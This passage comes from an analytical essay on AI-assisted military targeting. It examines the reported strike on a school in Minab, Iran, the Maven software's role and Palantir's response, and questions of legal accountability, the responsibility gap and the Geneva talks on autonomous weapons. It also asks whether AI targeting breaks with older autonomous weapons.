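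American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for first-day strikes would be unthinkable for a commander. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it asked for vetting remains unclear. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders say that lawyers scrutinise the standing target list and that reviewers would have looked over the targets in the final 24 to 48 hours.

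If all these people worked from the same entry, their number made little difference. A lawyer who reads that a building is part of an enemy naval base will correctly conclude that it is a lawful target, and so will two more lawyers with the same file. To catch the mistake, someone had to compare the file with the building itself.

Most of the officials whose job included such comparisons had gone, and none of them reviewed the Minab site. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered cuts of roughly 90 percent to the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one.

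It is unclear how long reviewers would have had for each target. Suppose the team had three 12-hour days to look at 1,000 targets. One person working alone would have had about two minutes for each, and ten people dividing the targets among them would have had about 22. Two minutes may be long enough to spot a football pitch and a playground in a clear satellite image, but it is far too short to find out who lives in an unmarked house. The mistake at Minab was easy to catch, so reviewers would not have needed hours for it, although they might need hours for many other targets.

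The last step was the missile, a Tomahawk, which flies to coordinates that people have chosen. It may compare the ground below with stored terrain data or images to navigate, but it does not judge what stands at the destination. Unlike a Harpy, it does not search for targets that fit a profile. The weapon did very well by an engineer's definition of reliability, since both munitions hit the building they were aimed at. Newer Tomahawks can accept a different target in flight, but that would have helped only if someone had noticed the error after launch.

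### What the investigators have found

Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the American military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, and that they pointed to the United States as responsible. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally examines all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it to do so for Minab.

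CNN's sources saw this as damage control. A year before, a similar assessment had contradicted President Trump's claims about the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, and the head of the agency had later lost his job. A US official told CNN instead that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disputed this. An independent investigation is a sensible response to such a strike, but it does not explain why the findings stayed at Central Command after the investigator submitted them in April.

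Public statements have been inconsistent. Trump at first blamed Iran. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June Trump said that nobody had hit the school on purpose, and in July that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. By then, members of Congress were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released anything since the elections on 3 November.

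The UN mission published its conclusions on 17 September. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the mission's main conclusion: there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that American forces had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately. The mission found no sign that anyone used the school for military purposes. It also considered the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target worse than negligence, because American forces had struck "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

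"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, so it presumably had to infer what American commanders knew without seeing their records. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings supports the inference, since a commander who overrides an alert about old data at least knows the data are old. That may not amount to knowing of a substantial risk to civilians. Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

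Reuters reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The American press accounts instead describe an old database entry for a fixed naval facility. Both could be true if a report about the commander moved an old target up the list. The failure to verify that new intelligence would then have been a second cause of the mistake. A corrected database might still have prevented the strike, because the officer who received the report would have seen that the building was a school.

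### What part Maven played

In March 2026, sources told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. They reasoned that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on Central Command's target list for years, so the military would not have needed AI to find it.

Later accounts give AI a larger role. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Erfan's summary of the same investigation says that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than that list. With Maven's help, staff prepared target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected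 Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "recommended" can mean several things. Maven probably took the existing database entry and proposed it, ranked it or matched it with a weapon. In that case, Semafor's sources would be right about where the error came from, and Bloomberg's would be right that the software passed it on. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. Maven might instead have examined imagery and wrongly identified a naval building, but no published account describes this, and it would be odd for a site already in the database.

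The missiles might have hit the school even without Maven, because the entry would have been just as wrong and planners working from printouts could have picked it too. But they could not have prepared as many targets in the same time. If CSIS is right that Maven allowed ten times as many strikes on the first day, most of the sites on that day's list would otherwise have had to wait. Nobody outside the military knows how high Minab ranked. The strike may have gone ahead without Maven if the site was among the top hundred. If it was near the bottom, the strike might have come days later or not at all, and someone might have looked at the building again in the meantime.

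Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a fair description of who maintains the database, but it makes the reported expectations at Central Command more worrying. If staff believed that Maven checked the intelligence, while Palantir considered such checks somebody else's job, nobody was doing them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco described a similar danger in their study of military AI, in which officers stop double-checking because they think the system already has.

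That belief could have caused harm even if Maven's software worked as intended. An investigation could establish whether users held it fairly easily, by comparing the claims in the training materials with what users thought. No evidence of this kind is public. David Petraeus, the retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. He is very likely right, but it is still unknown what that person had checked and what they assumed the software had checked.

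### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The United States had made much the same kind of mistake before, without any AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to attack the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency a few hundred metres away.

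George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress that July. The officer who prepared the target had the right street address and estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on parallel streets, but the estimate fell on the embassy. Reviewers should have caught this when they checked the coordinates against databases of protected sites, but those databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. An intelligence officer who doubted that the building was the arms agency raised the matter by telephone, but the bombing went ahead.

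In Belgrade, people started with a real military target but put it in the wrong place, and an outdated database did not reveal the mistake. The Minab mistake began with the outdated database itself. In each case, several people approved a target based on the same bad information, and somebody who had noticed a problem could not alert the people who needed to know.

The Belgrade embassy bombing is a serious objection to the idea that slowing down would be enough. The embassy was the only target the CIA nominated in that campaign, so the agency was not overwhelmed by the number of targets. More time with the same map and databases would not have corrected the embassy's address. A better-connected system might have, since American diplomats had visited the new building and knew where it was.

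Even so, AI could increase the danger by speeding up attacks, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose that one entry in 500 on a target list is as badly wrong as Minab's and that reviewers miss it. A force that attacks 100 sites a day will hit such a place about once every five days, while one that attacks 1,000 will hit about two on the first day, before anyone can learn from either mistake and correct the list.

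The United States also explained itself sooner in 1999. An American envoy gave the Chinese government an account of the bombing within six weeks. China did not accept the account, but outsiders could examine it. More than nine months after the Minab strike, the United States has not released an official account.

### What Central Command has changed

The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and, in words Erfan quotes, "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps could also reveal anomalies for people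 to examine.

This is a sensible idea for a case like Minab, even if it may look like treating overreliance on AI with more AI. Matching thousands of entries with recent maps and images is dull work, but software can repeat it the night before an attack. An alert that a football pitch has appeared inside a naval base is also much harder to dismiss than an alert that a file is old.

How useful such a check would be depends on how many false alarms it raises. Take a list of 1,000 targets with 10 wrong entries, and a check that flags nine of those along with 5 percent of the correct ones:

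9 + 0.05 × 990 ≈ 59 flags

Only about one flag in seven would be a real error, but five people could spend an hour on each of the 59 flags within a 12-hour day. These numbers are invented, and a check that flagged half the list would soon be ignored, as the age warnings were. The check would also be worthless if the software consulted only the target database and documents copied from it, because they would all list the school as a naval facility.

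Even a good AI check would miss places that no map shows, such as a clinic that opened in a private house last month. It also wouldn't help if commanders could bypass it as easily as they reportedly bypassed the earlier alerts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. An AI check makes this shortage a bigger problem because it produces more questions for those people to answer.

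Outsiders cannot easily judge the new procedures because Central Command does not appear to have published how many targets the procedures have removed. Few insiders could compare them with what went wrong either. According to Cohen's sources, the command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews, even though these could have helped commanders still launching strikes against Iran avoid another mistake.

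## Who answers for a wrongful strike

People who demand accountability for a strike like the one on the Minab school may want any of four things:

- criminal guilt, where a court convicts a person
- state responsibility, where the attacking country admits a breach of law and makes amends
- command discipline, where an armed force or agency punishes its own staff
- public explanation, where the people affected learn what happened and why

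A state can owe compensation even if none of its soldiers committed a crime, and an army can dismiss an officer without telling the victims' families anything. So AI could destroy one kind of accountability without destroying another.

### The duties and the threshold for a crime

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage at the time, so a barracks that has become a school no longer counts. Proportionality rules out attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target and limit the harm.

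Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, explains how a failure of precaution undermines the other two duties. An officer who sincerely mistakes a school for an empty naval building will expect few civilian deaths and so judge the attack proportionate. Feasible precautions depend on the time and resources available, so a ship's crew with 17 seconds can do much less than a planner with a month. According to the article, it is hard to see how relying on years-old data about a fixed building could meet the standard when ordinary satellite images showed that the building had changed.

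A breach of these duties is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians or civilian objects. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence is not enough.

Other courts have applied a lower standard. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, makes wilful attacks on civilians a grave breach, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that "wilful" includes recklessness. A reckless attacker knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. The UN mission on Minab used similar language, writing that American forces were aware of a substantial risk. The choice of standard matters a great deal for AI targeting because officers who rely on the software rarely want to hit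 civilians but may well know that it is sometimes wrong.

Under the Rome Statute, military commanders also answer for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Just Security applies a stricter test, conscious disregard of clear information, which the statute reserves for civilian superiors. The milder test may not help a prosecutor much in a case like Minab, because it still requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and none did if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake.

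### Four mistakes

Suppose a warship fires a homing missile at an enemy frigate. The frigate releases decoys, and the missile locks on to a civilian tanker instead. The crew aimed at a lawful target, so they did not intentionally attack a civilian ship. They may still have broken the duty of precaution if they fired into a busy shipping lane without checking what else was there. The warship's records should show who fired, at what, and what was on the radar, so investigators can find the person who made the decision, even if they conclude that person did nothing wrong.

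Responsibility is harder to assign when an air-defence battery in automatic mode shoots down an airliner, because nobody chose the airliner as a target. The relevant decisions came earlier, when programmers wrote the classification criteria and an officer switched on automatic mode. If the officer knew that civilian flights were crossing the area, a prosecutor could argue recklessness. If headquarters had said that the airspace was closed, the officer has a good defence, and headquarters comes under scrutiny instead. When the victims are friendly aircrew, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the rules protecting civilians do not apply, so the main remaining forms of accountability are disciplinary action and an explanation of what happened.

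A commander who approves a strike on a man proposed by AI software has the same duties as if an analyst had proposed him. According to Just Security, the target must actually be a military objective, but the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it was one. When the man turns out to be a teacher, the commander has probably committed no crime if she examined the evidence and was reasonably convinced. But if she had a week to decide and looked only at the name, she broke the duty of precaution.

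Whether she also committed a crime is less clear. Say she knows that one name in ten is wrong. Each approval then carries a 10 percent chance of killing the wrong person, but over 20 approvals the chance of at least one such mistake, if the errors are independent, is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If a commander approves 100 names unread, a wrongful strike is practically certain. The Rome Statute treats awareness that something "will occur in the ordinary course of events" as knowledge. One approval would not meet that test, but a policy of approving a hundred names unread might. A court would probably hesitate to convict on that near-certainty alone, since anyone who commands a long air campaign knows that some bombs will hit the wrong place. The case against the commander would be much stronger if checking each name for a few minutes would have removed most of the errors and she had decided against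 it.

The last mistake is the analyst's. Someone recorded a building as a barracks and nobody corrected the entry. The analyst did not order an attack and may not have known that one was coming, so a war crimes charge would almost certainly fail. Just Security considers dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the American military code, the most realistic charge for Minab. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

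It is hard to decide whom to charge. Many people may have been responsible for the entry over a decade, and the analyst who noticed the change in 2019 had at least recorded it. Just Security adds that the article covers only uniformed service members, which would exclude civilian analysts and a contractor's engineers.

Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands problem", in which a system's behaviour reflects choices by many people, from its designers to its users. They also describe a "black box" problem, in which investigators may be unable to establish why the system produced an output. Both problems already exist with autonomous weapons, but decision support extends them to earlier stages of the targeting cycle, where more people are involved and records of who decided what are usually worse.

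### The responsibility gap

In a 2007 article called "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that some autonomous weapons would leave nobody responsible for the people they killed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. A weapon that learns and chooses its own targets will sometimes act in ways that its designers and users can neither predict nor control.
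3. People are not responsible for what they can neither predict nor control.
4. When such a weapon chooses wrongly, neither the designer nor the commander is therefore responsible.
5. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. Nobody is responsible, so using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow had in mind machines far more independent than a Harpy and compared them to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

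The military lawyer Michael Schmitt and others reply that the commander is responsible, because a human decided to use the weapon. This is a good objection to the third premise. A driver who shuts his eyes cannot predict whom he will hit, but he is to blame for shutting his eyes. A commander is likewise to blame for releasing an unpredictable weapon near a town. The draft rules that the UN expert group discussed in August 2026 would have made this explicit. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under such a rule, the unpredictability in Sparrow's second premise would be grounds for blaming the commander.

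The reply is weaker when the commander did everything right. If the weapon passed demanding tests and she used it as instructed, a wrongful death may be nobody's fault, which Sparrow would count as a gap. But an artillery shell with a hidden defect can also kill a family without anyone being at fault, and few people conclude that artillery is always wrong. Anyone who holds the first premise must therefore either reject many ordinary weapons or accept some form of responsibility short of personal blame.

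The state could answer for a wrongful strike. Additional Protocol I makes a country responsible for everything its armed forces' members do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed going further with "war torts", which would make states pay for certain serious harms even when no individual was criminally guilty. This would help victims and give armies a financial reason to buy safer systems. It would not satisfy someone who thinks a particular person should answer for a death, and it requires a court that can hear the claim.

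Designers are the last group that might be held responsible. They choose the training data, tests and criteria, and Patriot's overly broad criteria show how much harm such choices can do. But designers rarely face legal liability. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system, and in 1992 an American appeals court dismissed the case because the deaths arose from combat.

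Governments disagree about whether an accountability gap exists. According to ThePrint, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in March 2026 that some states think new rules are needed to bridge "supposed accountability gaps", since existing obligations fall on states and individuals, not machines. *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed draft wording that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. That wording rules out blaming the software but does not establish which human is responsible.

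### When a person approves every target

Sparrow's argument does not work the same way for AI-assisted targeting, because an officer could have refused the strike. That officer had control over whether the man died, so there seems to be no gap in responsibility.

An officer's approval closes the accountability gap only formally if the officer got a name, a score and 20 seconds, and so had no basis for choosing which targets to refuse. When the officer is such a "passive approver", much of the responsibility for the strike belongs to whoever set the pace and decided what the officer would see.

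The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that the human takes all the blame, and called such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator with little real control can absorb blame and so protect the system and its makers. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had reportedly been watching a video on her phone, so she was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that required staying alert for hours with almost nothing to do.

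To avoid making a scapegoat of the officer who approved the target nomination, investigators of a wrongful strike would need to ask what she could have found out in the time she had, and who could have given her more time.

### What followed earlier mistakes

If armed forces regularly let operators absorb the blame, their past mistakes should show it. The table compares several.

| Strike | Official finding | Punishment | Payment | Publication |
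|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | The crew misread correct data | None | $61.8 million to families in 1996, without admitting liability | Redacted report within seven weeks |
| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | Wrong location, outdated databases | CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others | $4.5 million to victims, $28 million for the building | CIA director's testimony within three months |
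| Hospital in Kunduz, 2015 | Human errors and equipment failures; some staff broke the law of war unintentionally | Administrative measures against 16 people | $6,000 per death, $3,000 per injury | Redacted report after nearly seven months |
| Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020 | Iran blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without permission | An Iranian court sentenced ten people to prison | Iran offered $150,000 per victim | Report after 14 months, which Ukraine and Canada rejected |
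| Aid worker's family in Kabul, 2021 | Mistake, but no breach of the law of war | None | Promise of condolence payments | Summary after two months; redacted records after a newspaper sued |
| School in Minab, 2026 | Not released | None announced | None announced | None after nine months |

None of the American cases led to a criminal trial, and many individuals were not even reprimanded. The simpler worry that hardly anyone answers personally for these strikes therefore fits them better than Elish's does. However, the table doesn't show what happened to people's careers, and in most of these cases nobody was approving targets proposed by AI. A future inquiry could treat a junior officer who clicked "accept" on such a target more harshly.

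Iran's air defences shot down Flight 752, a civilian airliner, near Tehran. Iran later handed down prison sentences, but relatives of the victims called the trial a sham because they believed it protected senior commanders. Punishment alone does not give bereaved families the explanation they want, especially if they distrust the court.

How much the United States paid depended more on leverage than on fault. The Iran Air settlement came to about $249,000 for each of the 248 Iranian victims, roughly 40 times what the United States paid for a death in Kunduz. Iran had taken the United States to the International Court of Justice, partly under a bilateral treaty that the United States has since withdrawn from. The Minab families have no equally clear legal route. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept its jurisdiction, but that could expose Iranian forces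 to prosecution too.

The duty to investigate is better established. Just Security cites customary law and the Pentagon's own rules, which require an investigation when there is a credible allegation. It concludes that the law also requires the investigation to be public, but the rules it cites support this less clearly. That is a serious weakness for AI-assisted strikes, because outsiders can see a crater and missile fragments but not what the software proposed or how long anyone looked at it.

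### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to assess whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Because the review happens at this stage, it can prevent mistakes that courts would struggle to punish later.

It is disputed whether decision software counts as a "means or method" of warfare. The phrase is broader than "weapon", and a program that proposes whom to attack clearly affects how an army fights. But armies have never treated every map or filing system as a means of warfare, although a bad map can also send bombs to the wrong building. A sensible test would be whether the software recommends particular targets or attacks. Lavender, as Abraham describes it, would then need a review, while a program that only stores satellite images would not.

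In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari describes another way that analysis software might come under legal review. In September 2026 the UN expert group described an autonomous weapon as weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier wording, such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called the combination "functionally integrated". Sari gives the example of a military weather station that may send useful data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated. Under the new, looser wording, a sensor or analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can send data to one, and might then need an Article 36 review. Sari does not know whether governments intended this. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed.

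Even a mandatory review would have limits. A reviewer can approve software on the condition that officers get a minimum time per target, but an army can abandon that condition in a war. Maven's 90-day update cycle also raises the question of how much a model must change before it counts as new. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. Governments rarely publish the results of such reviews.

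### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft them. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only afterwards whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

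Decisions under the convention need consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient, while Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument. The Red Cross understandably regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, but the experts at least have to produce a text.

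States can build on the report they adopted by consensus in September, which includes measures on human control, responsibility and accountability. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes. Turkey said that the text creates no new legal obligations and that each state should carry out the weapon reviews mentioned in the text according to its own existing duties.

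Before the report's adoption, the ICRC repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and asked for a rule limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, which a weapon might strike after the bus has returned to ordinary use. The rule would make such errors less likely, but it depends on correct information. The database listed the Minab school as part of a naval facility, which would count as military by nature.

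The September report does not clearly cover decision support. It describes a system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A targeting system falls outside that description if an officer has to approve each strike and a pilot has to release the bomb, however little the officer checks. Lavender and "Where's Daddy?", as Abraham describes their use, would therefore probably fall outside it.

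A platform with a direct link to weapons could fit the description. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. Software that can send targets straight to a drone might qualify if it has a setting that skips human approval, even if an army promises never to use that setting. Governments could still argue that a disabled setting is not a capability.

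Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states: add decision support to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or leave it without a process. They think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on what states are politically willing to do. Adding it to the Geneva talks would use an existing forum and address software that armies already use to choose targets. But it would also give countries reluctant to accept binding rules another subject to disagree about, and any one of them can block the final text.

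## Whether AI-assisted targeting is a change of kind

States deciding whether to bring decision support into the Geneva talks need a view on whether AI-assisted targeting differs from older autonomous weapons in kind or only in degree. If it differs only in degree, the existing safeguards still work but need more staff, testing or care. If it differs in kind, a reason for accepting the older systems no longer applies, or a safeguard stops working however carefully people use it.

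*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum. Autonomy alone is therefore unlikely to mark a sharp break between older autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting, but something else could, such as the kinds of decisions the machines make.

### The case for continuity

People who see no break rely on some or all of these claims:

1. Machines have selected targets since the 1940s, and armed forces have long accepted this.
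2. What a system does in an attack matters morally and legally, not the technique it uses.
3. Armed forces already used databases and scores to decide whom to attack.
4. A human still approves each AI-assisted strike.

They conclude that AI-assisted targeting raises familiar questions on a larger scale.

Wood and colleagues write that autonomous weapons "have existed for decades", though they add that the early ones were simple and constrained. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller goes further, saying that even new autonomous weapons "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them". That is true of Phalanx but less true of a trained model, because nobody wrote the rules it applies.

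The philosopher Jovana Davidovic holds that "any moral difference arises from empirical fact about what works better", not from how far the operator is from the final decision. Federico Borsari quotes this with approval in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that the debate should be about autonomous targeting, not autonomous weapons, based on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners. Target selection runs through several phases of the targeting cycle, and she estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting.

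Choosing people to target by data has many precedents. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) describes how Robert McNamara, a former car company executive, ran the Vietnam War by statistics as US defence secretary. The main statistic was the body count, which pushed troops to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and wearing a conical hat could be enough to make someone a suspect. Suchman et al. describe data mining as a way of producing targets for the "war on terror", years before the public had heard of Lavender.

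The military lawyer Michael Schmitt makes the fullest case about the Israeli systems, in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He writes that Gospel applies the criteria analysts already use, and that "an analyst could perform the same task manually", though rarely as fast or as thoroughly. As he understands it, Lavender does even less. If the army intercepted a call from a suspect's phone about a rocket attack, an analyst would ask Lavender for everything known about that person, a more senior analyst would review the conclusion, and a separate planning cell would decide whether and how to attack. Israeli experts quoted in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) likewise place the two systems at the "very preliminary stages" of creating a target.

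Schmitt suggests that an army with such tools might sometimes break its duty to take feasible precautions by not using them. He acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how Israel uses the systems and relies on press reports, official explanations and conversations with targeting experts.

The claims for continuity fit together less well than they seem to, because the torpedo and the database are precedents for different things. Fido chose its target without anyone's approval, but only within acoustic range of where an aircrew had dropped it. Databases helped staff find people almost anywhere, though the staff still did much of the choosing. Neither is a precedent for software that proposes thousands of people as targets, each of whom an officer then approves in seconds. If human approval makes Lavender acceptable, it is irrelevant that torpedoes attacked without it.

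Ekelhof's emphasis on function also partly undermines the case. Lavender took over some of the work of the analysts who used to build the target list, so by function it is not a successor to Phalanx.

Schmitt's argument depends heavily on whether the search starts with a suspect or with the whole population. If an analyst starts with a suspect and looks up the file, Lavender is a faster card index. According to Abraham, the software starts with the population and picks out suspects, which no card index did.

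Someone can see AI-assisted targeting as continuous with older autonomous weapons and still object to Lavender. Bode and Watts agree that there is continuity but find it alarming. They argue that crews need to understand how a system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. They think air defence crews often could not do this, and that decades of such practice lowered the standard of human control before states had begun to discuss it. An officer who has 20 seconds to review a name from Lavender is worse placed than those crews on all three counts.

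### The case for a break

The opposing argument begins with the reasons why people tolerated the older weapons:

1. Users confined older autonomous weapons to a type of object, a place and a short time, and this did much to make them acceptable.
2. AI targeting software infers that a particular person or building is a lawful target.
3. It does this across a whole population and in great numbers.
4. Limits on object, place and time therefore do little to restrain it.

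On this view, AI-assisted targeting needs a justification of its own and cannot borrow one from Phalanx.

Borsari's article for CEPA supports the point about confinement, although he is not very worried about autonomous weapons. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, but it attacks only targets "within a specific holding area and radio frequency range" that its operator has chosen. Blanchard and Bruun list the same kinds of limit, on target type, duration and area, as standard ways to control an autonomous weapon before launch.

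Borsari calls older homing weapons deterministic "or, in simpler terms, predictable", but a system can be deterministic without being predictable. A model with frozen parameters is normally deterministic too, since it gives the same image the same score every time, but people cannot foresee its score for an image nobody has tried.

Renic and Schwarz argue that an AI system breaks a person down into data and calculates whether the result looks normal or threatening, so someone may become a target for reasons that have little to do with what they do or intend. They were writing about autonomous weapons, but their criticism fits Lavender better than it fits most drones, because recognising a tank doesn't require inferring anyone's loyalties. Schwarz later applied the criticism directly to Lavender and Gospel. In an interview with Tank, *Elke Schwarz*, she calls them not autonomous weapons but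 "systems that marginalise human agency" and put speed and scale first. Wood and colleagues also warn that nomination software lets people offload "the morally and legally weighty task of deciding upon targets".

Older weapons also relied on inference. The Patriot system classified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight path. But the Tornado was a physical object, and a second radar or a human observer could have shown that the classification was wrong. Whether a man belongs to an armed group depends on his role in an organisation, and he may look exactly like a neighbour who is not a member.

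Searching a whole population also creates errors of its own. Say that one civilian in 1,000 happens to have a militant's pattern of calls and contacts. An analyst who looks into 200 civilians because of tip-offs will probably never meet such a coincidence. A program that searches the data of two million civilians will find about 2,000 of them:

2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000

The rate is hypothetical, but the point holds for any rate above zero. The program can apply the analyst's own criteria, as Schmitt says Gospel does, and still produce mistakes the analyst would never have had the chance to make.

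The Belgian peace research institute GRIP (2025) dates Lavender's list of 37,000 people to the first weeks of the war. Schmitt puts the military wing of Hamas at 30,000 to 40,000 members and adds a few thousand for Islamic Jihad. The list therefore had about as many names as the two groups were thought to have members. A very good list would be about that long, but officers could get the same length from a mediocre one by adjusting the threshold for inclusion until the total seemed right.

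The case that AI-assisted targeting is a change of kind is weakest in how it describes older weapons. Those weapons were safe when users confined them, but users did not always do so. Landmines, which some people class as autonomous weapons, can stay active for decades, and Patriot batteries in 2003 operated in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask whether the objections to autonomous weapons are distinct from those that also apply to weapons people guide remotely. A similar comparison can show what is worrying about AI-assisted targeting, by changing one feature while keeping the rest the same and checking whether the worry remains.

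**A Phalanx with a neural network.** Suppose a navy replaces the gun's hand-written test with a model trained on radar tracks. The gun still defends one ship against objects that arrive within seconds, and it still makes no judgement about who belongs to an armed group. The crew can no longer list the tracks that would make it fire, so the navy needs far more testing and a new legal review. That is a serious worry about reliability, but engineers could reduce it by keeping the old rule as an outer limit:

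engage if (the old rule is met) and (score ≥ cut-off)

The gun with a trained model can fire only at targets the old gun would also have fired at. It may hold fire on a friendly helicopter that the old gun would have shot at, but it may also hold fire on a real missile. Adding a trained model to the gun does not by itself raise the concerns about Lavender.

A thought experiment takes Lavender as Abraham describes it and replaces the model with a hand-written points table. Officers decide that sharing a chat group with a known militant counts for 40 points, changing phones often for 30 and moving house often for 20, and they list everyone who scores more than 60. By assumption, their list is identical to Lavender's.

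Every teacher who was wrongly on the old list is also on the new one, and officers still approve each one as a target in 20 seconds, so almost all of the worry remains. Accountability does improve, because a lawyer can read the table and object that most of the city has moved house, and investigators can find out who signed it. But that advantage disappears if reproducing the list takes a table with a million lines.

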